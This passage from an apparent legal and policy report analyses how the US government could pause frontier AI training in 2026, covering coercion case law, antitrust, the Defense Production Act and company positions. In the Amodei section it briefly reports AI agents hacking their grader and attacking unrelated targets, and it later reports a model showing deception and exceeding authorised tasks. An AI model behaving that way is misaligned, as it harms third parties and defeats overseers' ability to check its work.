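Conner mainly argues that several measures can add up to a licensing system even if none of them is a licence. The administration sets the standard for new models, influences who gets early access and affects when the public can use them, all without explicit authority from Congress. He worries about favouritism and gives two hypothetical examples. A president could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while a rival in which his family had invested went ahead. Without published rules, such favouritism would be hard to detect.

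He wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Four days before the directive, the legal scholar J. Benton Heath raised a related objection in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026). Heath argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Ordinary rulemaking gives a judge much more to examine than a private telephone call does, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain its final choice. A company can then ask a court to review the result.

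The government's case for discretion depends on speed and secrecy. An agency may need a year or more to write a rule, and by then companies will have released several generations of models. Public details of the cyber tests could show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and help developers train their models to pass. The June order also presents cooperation as a way to protect security without "overly burdensome regulation". Just Security adds that the Commerce Department may have no alternative to one-off private directives unless the administration considers broader safety rules.

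These are good reasons to act quickly and to keep the tests classified, but they do not justify hiding the whole procedure. The White House could publish who decides, how long each stage takes and how a company can appeal without revealing any test questions. Companies would then know what cooperation involves, and officials could still intervene in an emergency.

### When pressure becomes unlawful coercion

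Officials may ask, argue and criticise, but the Supreme Court has held that they may not use threats of government action to suppress speech that the First Amendment protects. In the leading early case, *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor notices listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating and mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions. It also circulated its lists to the police, who visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Court ruled that the state had created an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the notices.

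The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because it advocated for gun rights. In one meeting, she allegedly offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. To identify coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned harmful consequences. An appeals court later held that Vullo was still immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

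On these factors, the request to OpenAI was probably lawful. The two White House offices that made it had no power to license models, and nobody has reported an explicit threat. OpenAI's best evidence of a threat would have been Lutnick's involvement, since his department had just restricted Anthropic. But Altman publicly described the talks as collaborative, which would have made it hard to claim that he felt threatened. The directive against Anthropic was a formal order, so the main dispute there would instead have been whether the export statute allowed it.

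A request to stop training fits this case law less well than a request to delay a release, because *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech. Delaying a release keeps users from software that writes text for them, and several courts have treated computer code as expression, though they have also let governments regulate what code does. Training is further from expression because it adjusts numbers inside a model, and a compute threshold depends on the number of operations, regardless of the model's output. Companies could make the untested argument, mentioned in the 2023 Brookings commentary, that the First Amendment protects training on lawfully obtained data. A court might well find that a compute limit regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. If officials could constitutionally impose such a limit directly, pressing a company to accept it would not by itself violate the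 First Amendment.

The company's case would be much stronger if officials had singled it out for its opinions. Suppose they asked only one developer to stop training, a week after its chief executive criticised the president, and hinted that a rival with friendlier views could continue. The developer could argue that the request punished protected speech, whatever the legal status of training.

A company without a speech claim could argue that an official was threatening to use a statutory power for a purpose Congress never intended. This is easier to argue after the official carries out the threat, because the court then has a formal decision to review. By then, however, the company has already taken the risk it could have avoided by complying with the voluntary request.

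Customers and suppliers would have an even harder time suing over federal pressure to pause training. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over federal pressure on social media platforms because the plaintiffs could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the restrictions they complained of. AI companies often have their own safety reasons for pausing, as OpenAI did in August. A chip supplier that lost business during a voluntary pause would have to prove that the company would have kept training without federal pressure.

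### Delaying a release and halting research

The requests in June concerned finished models. Amazon's researchers could demonstrate a specific weakness, Anthropic could train a classifier to block it, and government testers could check the result, so both sides could tell when the hold should end. Officials who halted training would have no such test for when to lift the halt. They would have to rely on forecasts, evidence from earlier models, or general conditions such as better security at the company.

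A release hold does not restrict most research. OpenAI could keep training its next model while 20 companies tried out GPT-5.6. The order against Anthropic came closer to restricting research because it cut off the company's foreign employees from both models. Many AI researchers working in the United States are foreign nationals, so a longer ban on their access could slow the development of the next model even if it did not restrict training directly.

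The government's influence is greatest just before a release, when a company has already paid for the training and every day of delay postpones revenue. A company in the middle of a training run needs less official goodwill, but it will need some when the model is ready. Officials could exploit this by hinting that refusing to pause would lead to a slower review later. The company would struggle to prove that a long review was a punishment, because the public does not know how long a normal one should take.

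## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the White House reply

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several heads of AI companies asked the US government to help them slow down, and the president refused. Nobody asked for a halt to training, but the executives said publicly how far they would go and what they wanted in return, which helps predict how each company would answer a request to pause.

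### The staff letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that they wanted Washington to support an international framework for doing this.

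The letter did not ask anyone to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who wanted it to go further, admires its wording in his post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He points out that it separated preparing for an intervention from intervening now, and avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown". This wording probably won the letter more signatures, but it also makes the letter weak evidence of support for a pause, because employees who want the government to be able to intervene can still disagree about when it should.

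Some senior staff soon went beyond preparation. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive made the most detailed proposal on 12 September, days after one of the company's researchers resigned with a public warning about AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked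 targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.

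Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing. The steps need not happen in that order.

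Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models far more informative. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two to work on alignment before AI became critically powerful.

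Critics questioned his motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the plan would concentrate technological and economic power in Anthropic (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself at all. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to let someone other than the market leader set the limit.

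### The replies from other companies

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. He expected AI progress to remain rapid, but wrote that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

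Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, which gave Musk a business interest in its goodwill. Earlier that summer, Musk had suggested that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, because he doubted that officials had the expertise to judge them.

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, collects the other replies. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, thought that the details needed work but that "the direction is correct". He had proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

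Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected coordination, arguing that every company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also thought each company should set its own pace and said, "We don't need any new laws."

### Trump's refusal and Sacks's answer

President Trump rejected the idea within two days. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He then posted that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On 14 September he described the campaign for a slowdown as politically motivated in a phone call to Huang, who took the call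 on stage at an event.

David Sacks, who still co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on his Bloomberg interview, says he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they needed to, without asking for an exemption from antitrust or liability law in return. He argued that making a safe product was a basic duty and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He was open to transparency and auditing rules if the auditors were truly independent.

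Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wanted to discipline the companies through product liability instead of a system of government approvals. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful and leaves technical decisions to the people who understand them best. It works less well for very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and a court may not be able to trace an attack to one model. Liability also doesn't protect a company that slows down from a careless rival, which might take its customers or cause a disaster that affects everyone.

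### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks later, the administration and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is much weaker than pacing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as one page long and deliberately light-touch. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and a company that breaks it faces no penalty. Its reported terms don't limit how much or how fast a company trains.

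Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Basu finds a vague reference in the accord to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for tougher rules. Like the 2023 commitments, the accord did not ask companies to give up a training run. It could still make a later pause easier, because auditors already working inside a company could check a halt sooner than officials starting from nothing.

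### Why neither of two companies stops alone

Axios described the companies' position in July as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. For example, suppose companies A and B each decide whether to pause for 90 days. The invented figures below are each company's profit in billions of dollars, minus its expected cost from a serious accident.

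| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A trains | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A earns 6 by training and 4 by pausing. If B trains, A earns 2 by training and nothing by pausing. A therefore trains in either case, and so does B. They end up with 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paused.

A penalty can change the outcome. In this example, training earns a company 2 more than pausing, whatever the other does, so both will pause if

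chance of detection × penalty > $2 billion

The penalty has to exceed $4 billion if the chance of detection is 50%, and $20 billion if it is 10%. The September accord has no penalty, so it does not satisfy the condition even if detection is certain.

Detection can deter cheating even without a fine if the other company can respond. Suppose A and B both promise to pause, and each will restart at once if an auditor catches the other cheating. A gets 4 if both pause, 6 if it cheats undetected, and 2 if the auditor catches it early and B restarts. With a detection chance of p, cheating yields 6 − 4p on average, which is less than 4 if p is above 50%. A non-binding pause could therefore last with good enough inspections, provided both companies start by expecting the other to pause. If A expects B to train anyway, A will still train.

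A request to one company therefore has different effects from a request to all of them. If only A paused, it would lose $2 billion and B would gain an extra $4 billion, while B's model would remain as dangerous as before. Asking both allows for a joint pause, which is the better outcome, but each company still needs evidence that the other will comply. Officials could ask for conditional promises, under which the pause would begin only when every company had accepted and inspectors were in place.

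Real companies differ more than A and B do. A pause keeps companies in their current order, which suits the leader and may hurt a company hoping to catch up. If B were behind and a joint pause would earn it only 1, B would prefer that both companies train, and no assurance about A would change its mind. Only an expected penalty above $5 billion would stop B from training. This may help explain why Meta, which has been trying to catch up, was less enthusiastic about coordination than Anthropic. A threshold set above B's current level would make a pause more attractive to B, as the GPT-4 limit in the 2023 open letter did for weaker developers, but A would have less reason to accept it.

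### The antitrust problem

A and B could escape the dilemma by signing a contract, but the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an executive, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for price-fixing and similar schemes. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

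A pact to stop training could look like an agreement to restrict output. The companies would reply that it was a safety standard, and courts often accept standards that competitors write together. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Competitors could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition was dangerous, which is close to what AI companies would have to argue. An agreement about innovation can also violate antitrust law without affecting prices. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

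Encouragement from the White House would not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had jointly bought surplus gasoline to raise prices in the Midwest, and they argued that federal officials had known about the programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them". Congress had created a formal procedure for approving such arrangements, and the companies had not used it.

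An administration would be unlikely to prosecute companies for doing what it had asked, but customers and state attorneys general could sue. So could a later administration, since the time limit for a damages claim is normally four years. A company's lawyers would have to consider how an unfriendly administration in 2029 would view a request made by telephone.

Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by deciding separately, because competitors that respond in the same way to the same public facts have not necessarily made an agreement. However, in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors identical demands, with all eight names on each letter. The Court inferred a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal and that the plan depended on their joining. The conditional promises that would best solve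 the dilemma could therefore look like evidence of an agreement, although a judge might well treat the government differently from a cinema operator. Regular public reports from outside auditors would be safer, because companies would not need to talk to their rivals to find out whether they had stopped.

Competitors may also jointly ask the government for a law or order that would restrict competition, because the Sherman Act generally does not apply to lobbying. The companies can therefore legally campaign together for a compulsory pause even if they cannot agree on a voluntary one.

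The Justice Department can offer some reassurance through a business review letter. Companies describe what they plan to do, and the department tells them whether it currently intends to sue. The process often takes months, but officials can speed it up. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the department promised to answer requests about public health projects within a week of receiving the necessary information, and it quickly approved cooperation among medical suppliers. A favourable letter makes prosecution very unlikely, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, states or judges, and the department can later decide to sue.

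Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence under federal supervision, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. In an emergency, it can also protect them from breach-of-contract claims. The section is permanent, but Congress has to renew many of the act's main powers.

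Under section 708, the president or a delegated official must first find a possible direct threat to national defence or preparedness. A federal official then holds meetings with the companies and keeps a record of what they say. The Attorney General, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The government publishes the agreement, which can last up to five years. During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 for an agreement on medical supplies. That process took about three months, from a public meeting in May 2020 to an agreement in August, so a 90-day pause on AI training could end before a similar agreement was ready.

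Section 708 also might not cover a pause. The government has generally used it to secure more of something, such as tankers or protective equipment, while a pause would reduce the number of new AI models. But the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and officials could argue that a pause would help prevent cyberattacks on it. Section 708 is probably the best existing legal basis for a voluntary pact, but using it requires approval from an administration whose adviser has already ruled out an antitrust exemption.

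### The China objection

Trump refused mainly because of competition with China (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). If American companies stopped and Chinese ones continued, the United States could lose its lead and still face the dangers of advanced AI, with less influence over how developers managed them. This objection applies to any purely American pause, even if the companies fully complied.

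The United States could delay its AI progress by about the length of its lead before China caught up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up. If Chinese developers kept working at their present speed, a 90-day halt would use up about a quarter of that lead and a six-month halt about half. If American companies instead worked at half speed, China would draw level after about two years, during which American developers would have made one year's normal progress.

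That is a rough limit. Halting only training runs above 10^26 FLOP would let much American research continue, so it would use up less of the lead than a complete stop. Chinese developers might also slow somewhat, as the AI Futures Project expects. But if AI is now accelerating its own development, each month may matter more than the one before. Theft of an unreleased model could also eliminate much of the lead overnight, with or without a pause, which is a good reason to make security a condition of any pause.

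Amodei shares this objection to a halt, and Anthropic wants the US government to keep the most advanced chips out of China. ABC News reports that, of the agreements he proposes, he considers a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while each side kept its deterrent, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice relatively little strategic advantage.

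This is a good argument for a limit that both countries observe, but a weaker one for an American pause, because the Cold War treaties restricted both sides. Amodei also wants an extra year or two for safety research, and the United States acting alone could gain only about one year before China caught up. Any further time would have to come from an agreement with China or from export controls that kept Chinese developers further behind. There has been some progress on cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline would not limit the pace of AI development.

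The China objection is therefore much stronger against a pause of a year or more than against a 90-day pause. A government that accepted the one-year estimate could halt training for 90 days and keep most of the lead, if it was confident that the halt would end on time.

### What the companies did, and how each would answer a request

By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed the accord and taken other steps. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and postponed its next pretraining run until January. OpenAI had halted some of its training in August and September and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and relays a *Wall Street Journal* account of more deception and trouble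 staying within authorised tasks.

Other parts of OpenAI's record point the other way. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that staff had warned OpenAI's executives about safety months before the hacking began, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings. On the day of the accord, the company introduced a range of products intended to make AI more independent. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

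Employees may also influence how Anthropic and OpenAI respond. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back. Companies need their engineers to train models, so an executive who refused a request to pause might face resignations or leaks. But the article does not give the share of staff who wanted to stop, and managers could assign the work to those who wanted to continue.

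There is no known survey of the companies about a pause or published forecast of their responses, so predictions have to rely on what the companies have said and done. The table assumes that the White House asks all of them to halt training above 10^26 FLOP for 90 days, with outside checks but no penalty.

| Company | What its leader said | What it did by December | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
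| Anthropic | Slow down, but do not halt training | Admitted evaluators; delayed pretraining | Yes, if rivals also stop |
| OpenAI | Pacing is worth its cost, but does not mean stopping | Halted some training twice; shelved a model | Probably yes, with pressure for an early end |
| Google | The direction of Amodei's plan is correct | Signed the accord; no known halt | Uncertain |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Amodei is right | Signed the accord; no known halt | Uncertain |
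| Meta | Each company should set its own pace | Signed the accord; no known halt | Probably no |
| Nvidia | Market forces are enough | Signed the accord; no known halt | Probably no, though it trains few large models |

Anthropic is the most likely to agree, because a request to every company would address its main objection to pausing. If the government asked only Anthropic, the company might accept a pause of a few weeks but probably not 90 days. OpenAI will interrupt training after a serious incident, but so far it has done so only on its own terms. Both companies would probably try to negotiate what the pause covered.

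Google is harder to predict. Hassabis supports standards and slower progress, but he does not run Google's parent company, and its leaders have other businesses to consider. In 2023, Google's chief executive thought a pause would need government involvement, and a request from the White House would supply some of it. Musk signed the 2023 letter and still built xAI, so his support for Amodei is weak evidence of what SpaceX would do.

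Meta's refusal would matter most, because the other developers could cite it as a reason to continue. Zuckerberg could decline on principle, since he argues that companies can slow down by themselves, and Meta depends less on government contracts than on advertising. Nvidia has less training to stop but could lose chip sales if its customers expected a long halt. Because Huang has direct access to the president, Nvidia might have more effect by lobbying against the request than by ignoring it.

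A pause may be incomplete even if each company is fairly likely to agree. If five developers each had a 70% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all five would agree is about 17%. Their decisions would influence one another, however, so general acceptance or general refusal is more likely than if they decided independently. It would help officials to get Google's answer early, because three of the largest developers would be more persuasive to Meta than two companies that already favour slowing down.

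The president's record could also make a request more persuasive. If an administration that had dismissed fears about AI asked companies to stop, executives would assume that officials had learned something alarming. They might comply for a few weeks while they found out what it was. To keep them from restarting after that, officials would have to share the evidence, which could be difficult if it was classified or came from a competitor's model.

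## The Defense Production Act as a basis for a binding order

If Meta or another developer refused to pause, the president would need a legal power to compel it. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 so that the armed forces could get steel, copper and other supplies ahead of civilian buyers. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, puts the act first among the existing powers that officials might use to oversee AI development. The memorandum also concludes that a full licensing system would need new legislation.

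### An Act that expires on 11 December

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. They would have expired on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap spending law. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the bill 90–6 and the House 370–48, and it became law on 2 September. The extension clause, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes only the expiry date.

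By 30 November, Congress had not agreed on another stopgap. Government funding runs out on the same day as the Act, and *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes a senator who expected another temporary law lasting until February or March. Congress could extend the Act in the same bill, as it did in September, but it has let the Act lapse before. After a lapse in 1990, President George H. W. Bush had to imitate some of the Act's provisions by executive order during the Gulf War, according to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief from the free-market Mercatus Center.

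A president who ordered a 90-day halt on 5 December would therefore lose the authority for it six days later unless Congress acted. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that do not expire, including section 707, which protects companies that obey an order, and section 708, which covers voluntary agreements between competitors. After a lapse, the president could still use the Act to support a voluntary pause but not to compel one.

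The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, H.R. 7688, that would renew the Act for longer, until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. The bill would let the president use the Act's main powers of compulsion only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit would probably not be much of an obstacle, since a president prepared to halt AI training could declare a national emergency the same day.

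### Priorities and allocations

Section 101 lets the president require any capable company to accept defence orders and fill them before other orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities if he judges that national defence requires it, with wide discretion over amounts and conditions. A halt would depend mainly on the allocation power, because a ban on training is not an order for goods or services.

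In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) describes priority orders as routine, including for software and computer services. The government used its allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but the former military appeals judge James Baker, whom Rozenshtein cites, found that officials have barely used it since.

Priority orders could still reduce training indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the government could order computing time from the cloud companies, which would have to supply it before serving their AI customers. But the government would have to pay, and Anthropic's research computing alone is worth about $6.5 billion over 90 days. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund for purchases under the Act, enough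 to buy that capacity for about two weeks. By late October, the Energy Department had announced up to about $590 million of spending under the Act on a pipeline, power lines, coal plants and a coal terminal. This approach would work less well against Google, which runs its own data centres. A judge might also question the orders, because keeping chips away from someone else is an unusual reason to buy supplies.

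To protect civilian buyers, section 101 requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence. The second is that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service treats these findings as a condition for any use of section 101, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution.

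An order telling a few named developers how to use their own chips might therefore need no such findings, but an order forbidding every cloud company to rent out enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 FLOP probably would. Officials could easily show that advanced chips are scarce. They would find it harder to show that defence needs required control of the market, because AI training is not known to have left the military short of chips.

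### Inspections, lawsuits and speed

Section 705 could help officials verify that companies had halted training. It lets the president demand reports and records, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's premises when necessary to enforce the Act. The evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 depend on the companies' consent, whereas a Commerce Department inspector would have a legal right to information. An inspector whom the company turned away might still need a warrant, and Section 705 would be of little use if a court had struck down the halt.

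Section 707 protects a company from damages and penalties for anything that results from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. If a halt made a developer late in delivering a model it had promised a customer by March, the customer could not collect damages for the delay. However, the section does not require the government to cover a company's losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to reimburse chemical companies for a settlement with Vietnam veterans, even though the companies had made the herbicide Agent Orange under compulsory orders.

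The Act may also protect companies that respond to informal pressure. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over aircraft delivered late during the Vietnam War. An appeals court held that informal government demands to put military work first could excuse the delays, because officials had the power to issue formal orders. A company that paused at the White House's request could cite this decision, but only if the Act would have allowed officials to order the pause, so its lawyers would much prefer a written order.

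Section 709 normally requires officials to publish a regulation under the Act and accept comments for at least 30 days, but they can skip this step for a temporary regulation if they find that urgent circumstances make it impracticable and publish their reasons. The section exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking but not from its rules on judicial review. A judge could therefore examine an AI halt much as Judge Feldman examined the drilling moratorium in 2010.

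### Whether the penalties would deter a frontier company

Under section 103, wilfully disobeying an order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. At the rental price assumed earlier, a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $250,000 an hour, so the maximum fine would pay for about 2.4 minutes of training. H.R. 7688 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, enough for 24 minutes. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted the same change in June as a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill.

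For a misdemeanour of this kind, general federal sentencing law raises the maximum fine for an organisation to $200,000, or twice what it gained from the offence. If prosecutors could prove that a company gained $2.5 billion by launching its next model 90 days earlier than a halt allowed, the maximum would be $5 billion. A fine that large would matter to the company, but a jury would have to agree on the gain, and the case might take years.

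An injunction would be a more immediate threat. Section 706 lets the government ask a judge to order compliance, and a company that ignored the order would be in contempt of court. The judge could then impose a fine that grew every day until the company stopped training. An executive or engineer who launched a forbidden run would also be risking prison for the company's benefit.

A company is unlikely to defy an order openly. Rozenshtein agrees with Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic, if faced with an order, would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. If a company responded to a training halt in the same way, the outcome would depend on whether the judge thought the Act authorised the halt, and the size of the fine for disobeying would hardly matter.

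### Executive Order 14110

The main precedent for applying the Act to AI training is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training and security measures, identify who held the model weights and share the results of red-team tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power.

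The order did not specify which part of the Act it used. Bullock and colleagues concluded that it relied mainly on section 705, partly because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" matches that section. The Commerce Department had generally used section 705 to survey industries that supply the military, and had last surveyed AI in 1994.

The department began requiring reports by 29 January 2024. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described them as a survey requiring companies to disclose every new large language model they trained, along with safety data. Neither the department nor the companies published the reports, so their contents are not publicly known. No model released before the order's revocation is publicly known to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and much of the reporting may have concerned plans or unfinished runs. In September 2024, the department proposed a permanent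 rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

Mehra argues that Biden's order went beyond the Act. The Act's declared policy is to ensure adequate productive capacity and supply, and past presidents mostly used it to obtain physical goods, from minerals in the 1950s to ventilators in 2020. Reports on whether an AI model is safe do not increase capacity or supply. Mehra accepts that section 705 was a plausible source for the disclosure rules, but objects that the order addressed speculative future dangers and present harms, such as job losses, with no direct connection to national security.

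Bullock and colleagues consider the main public objections "legally dubious", including the claim that the Act is about "production… not restriction". Their argument is the stronger one on section 705, which is broadly worded and lets officials study an industry without ordering anything from it. The order's questions about what companies could build and how much computing power they had were the legally safest part, because the department's older surveys included similar questions. Continuous reporting of red-team results was a bigger departure from past practice.

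No company is known to have sued, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any court had ruled on it. The companies' cooperation is weak evidence of how they would respond to a halt, since reporting a training run is much less of a burden than stopping it. A future administration could still use section 705 to find out who was training above a threshold before deciding whether to order anyone to stop.

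### The order that closed the gold mines

A much closer precedent for a halt is Limitation Order L-208, which the War Production Board issued on 8 October 1942 to close most American gold mines. The board ran the country's war economy. Copper mines were badly short of skilled workers, while gold had little military use. The order gave owners seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to end everything except the work needed to keep the mines safe and their equipment in repair. It exempted the smallest mines. The board lifted the order in the summer of 1945.

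The board relied on the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the president allocate materials and facilities when defence needs would cause a shortage of them. Officials could not simply send gold miners to the copper mines, so they prohibited mine owners from using materials and equipment to keep digging and hoped the miners would move.

The allocation wording in the Defense Production Act is nearly identical to that in the 1942 law. Government lawyers could argue that Congress chose this wording in 1950 knowing that officials had used it to close the gold mining industry. But the wartime law required a shortage, and the gold mines were using labour and equipment that other mines needed. AI training does not obviously deprive a defence programme of anything.

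### Compensation for a halted business

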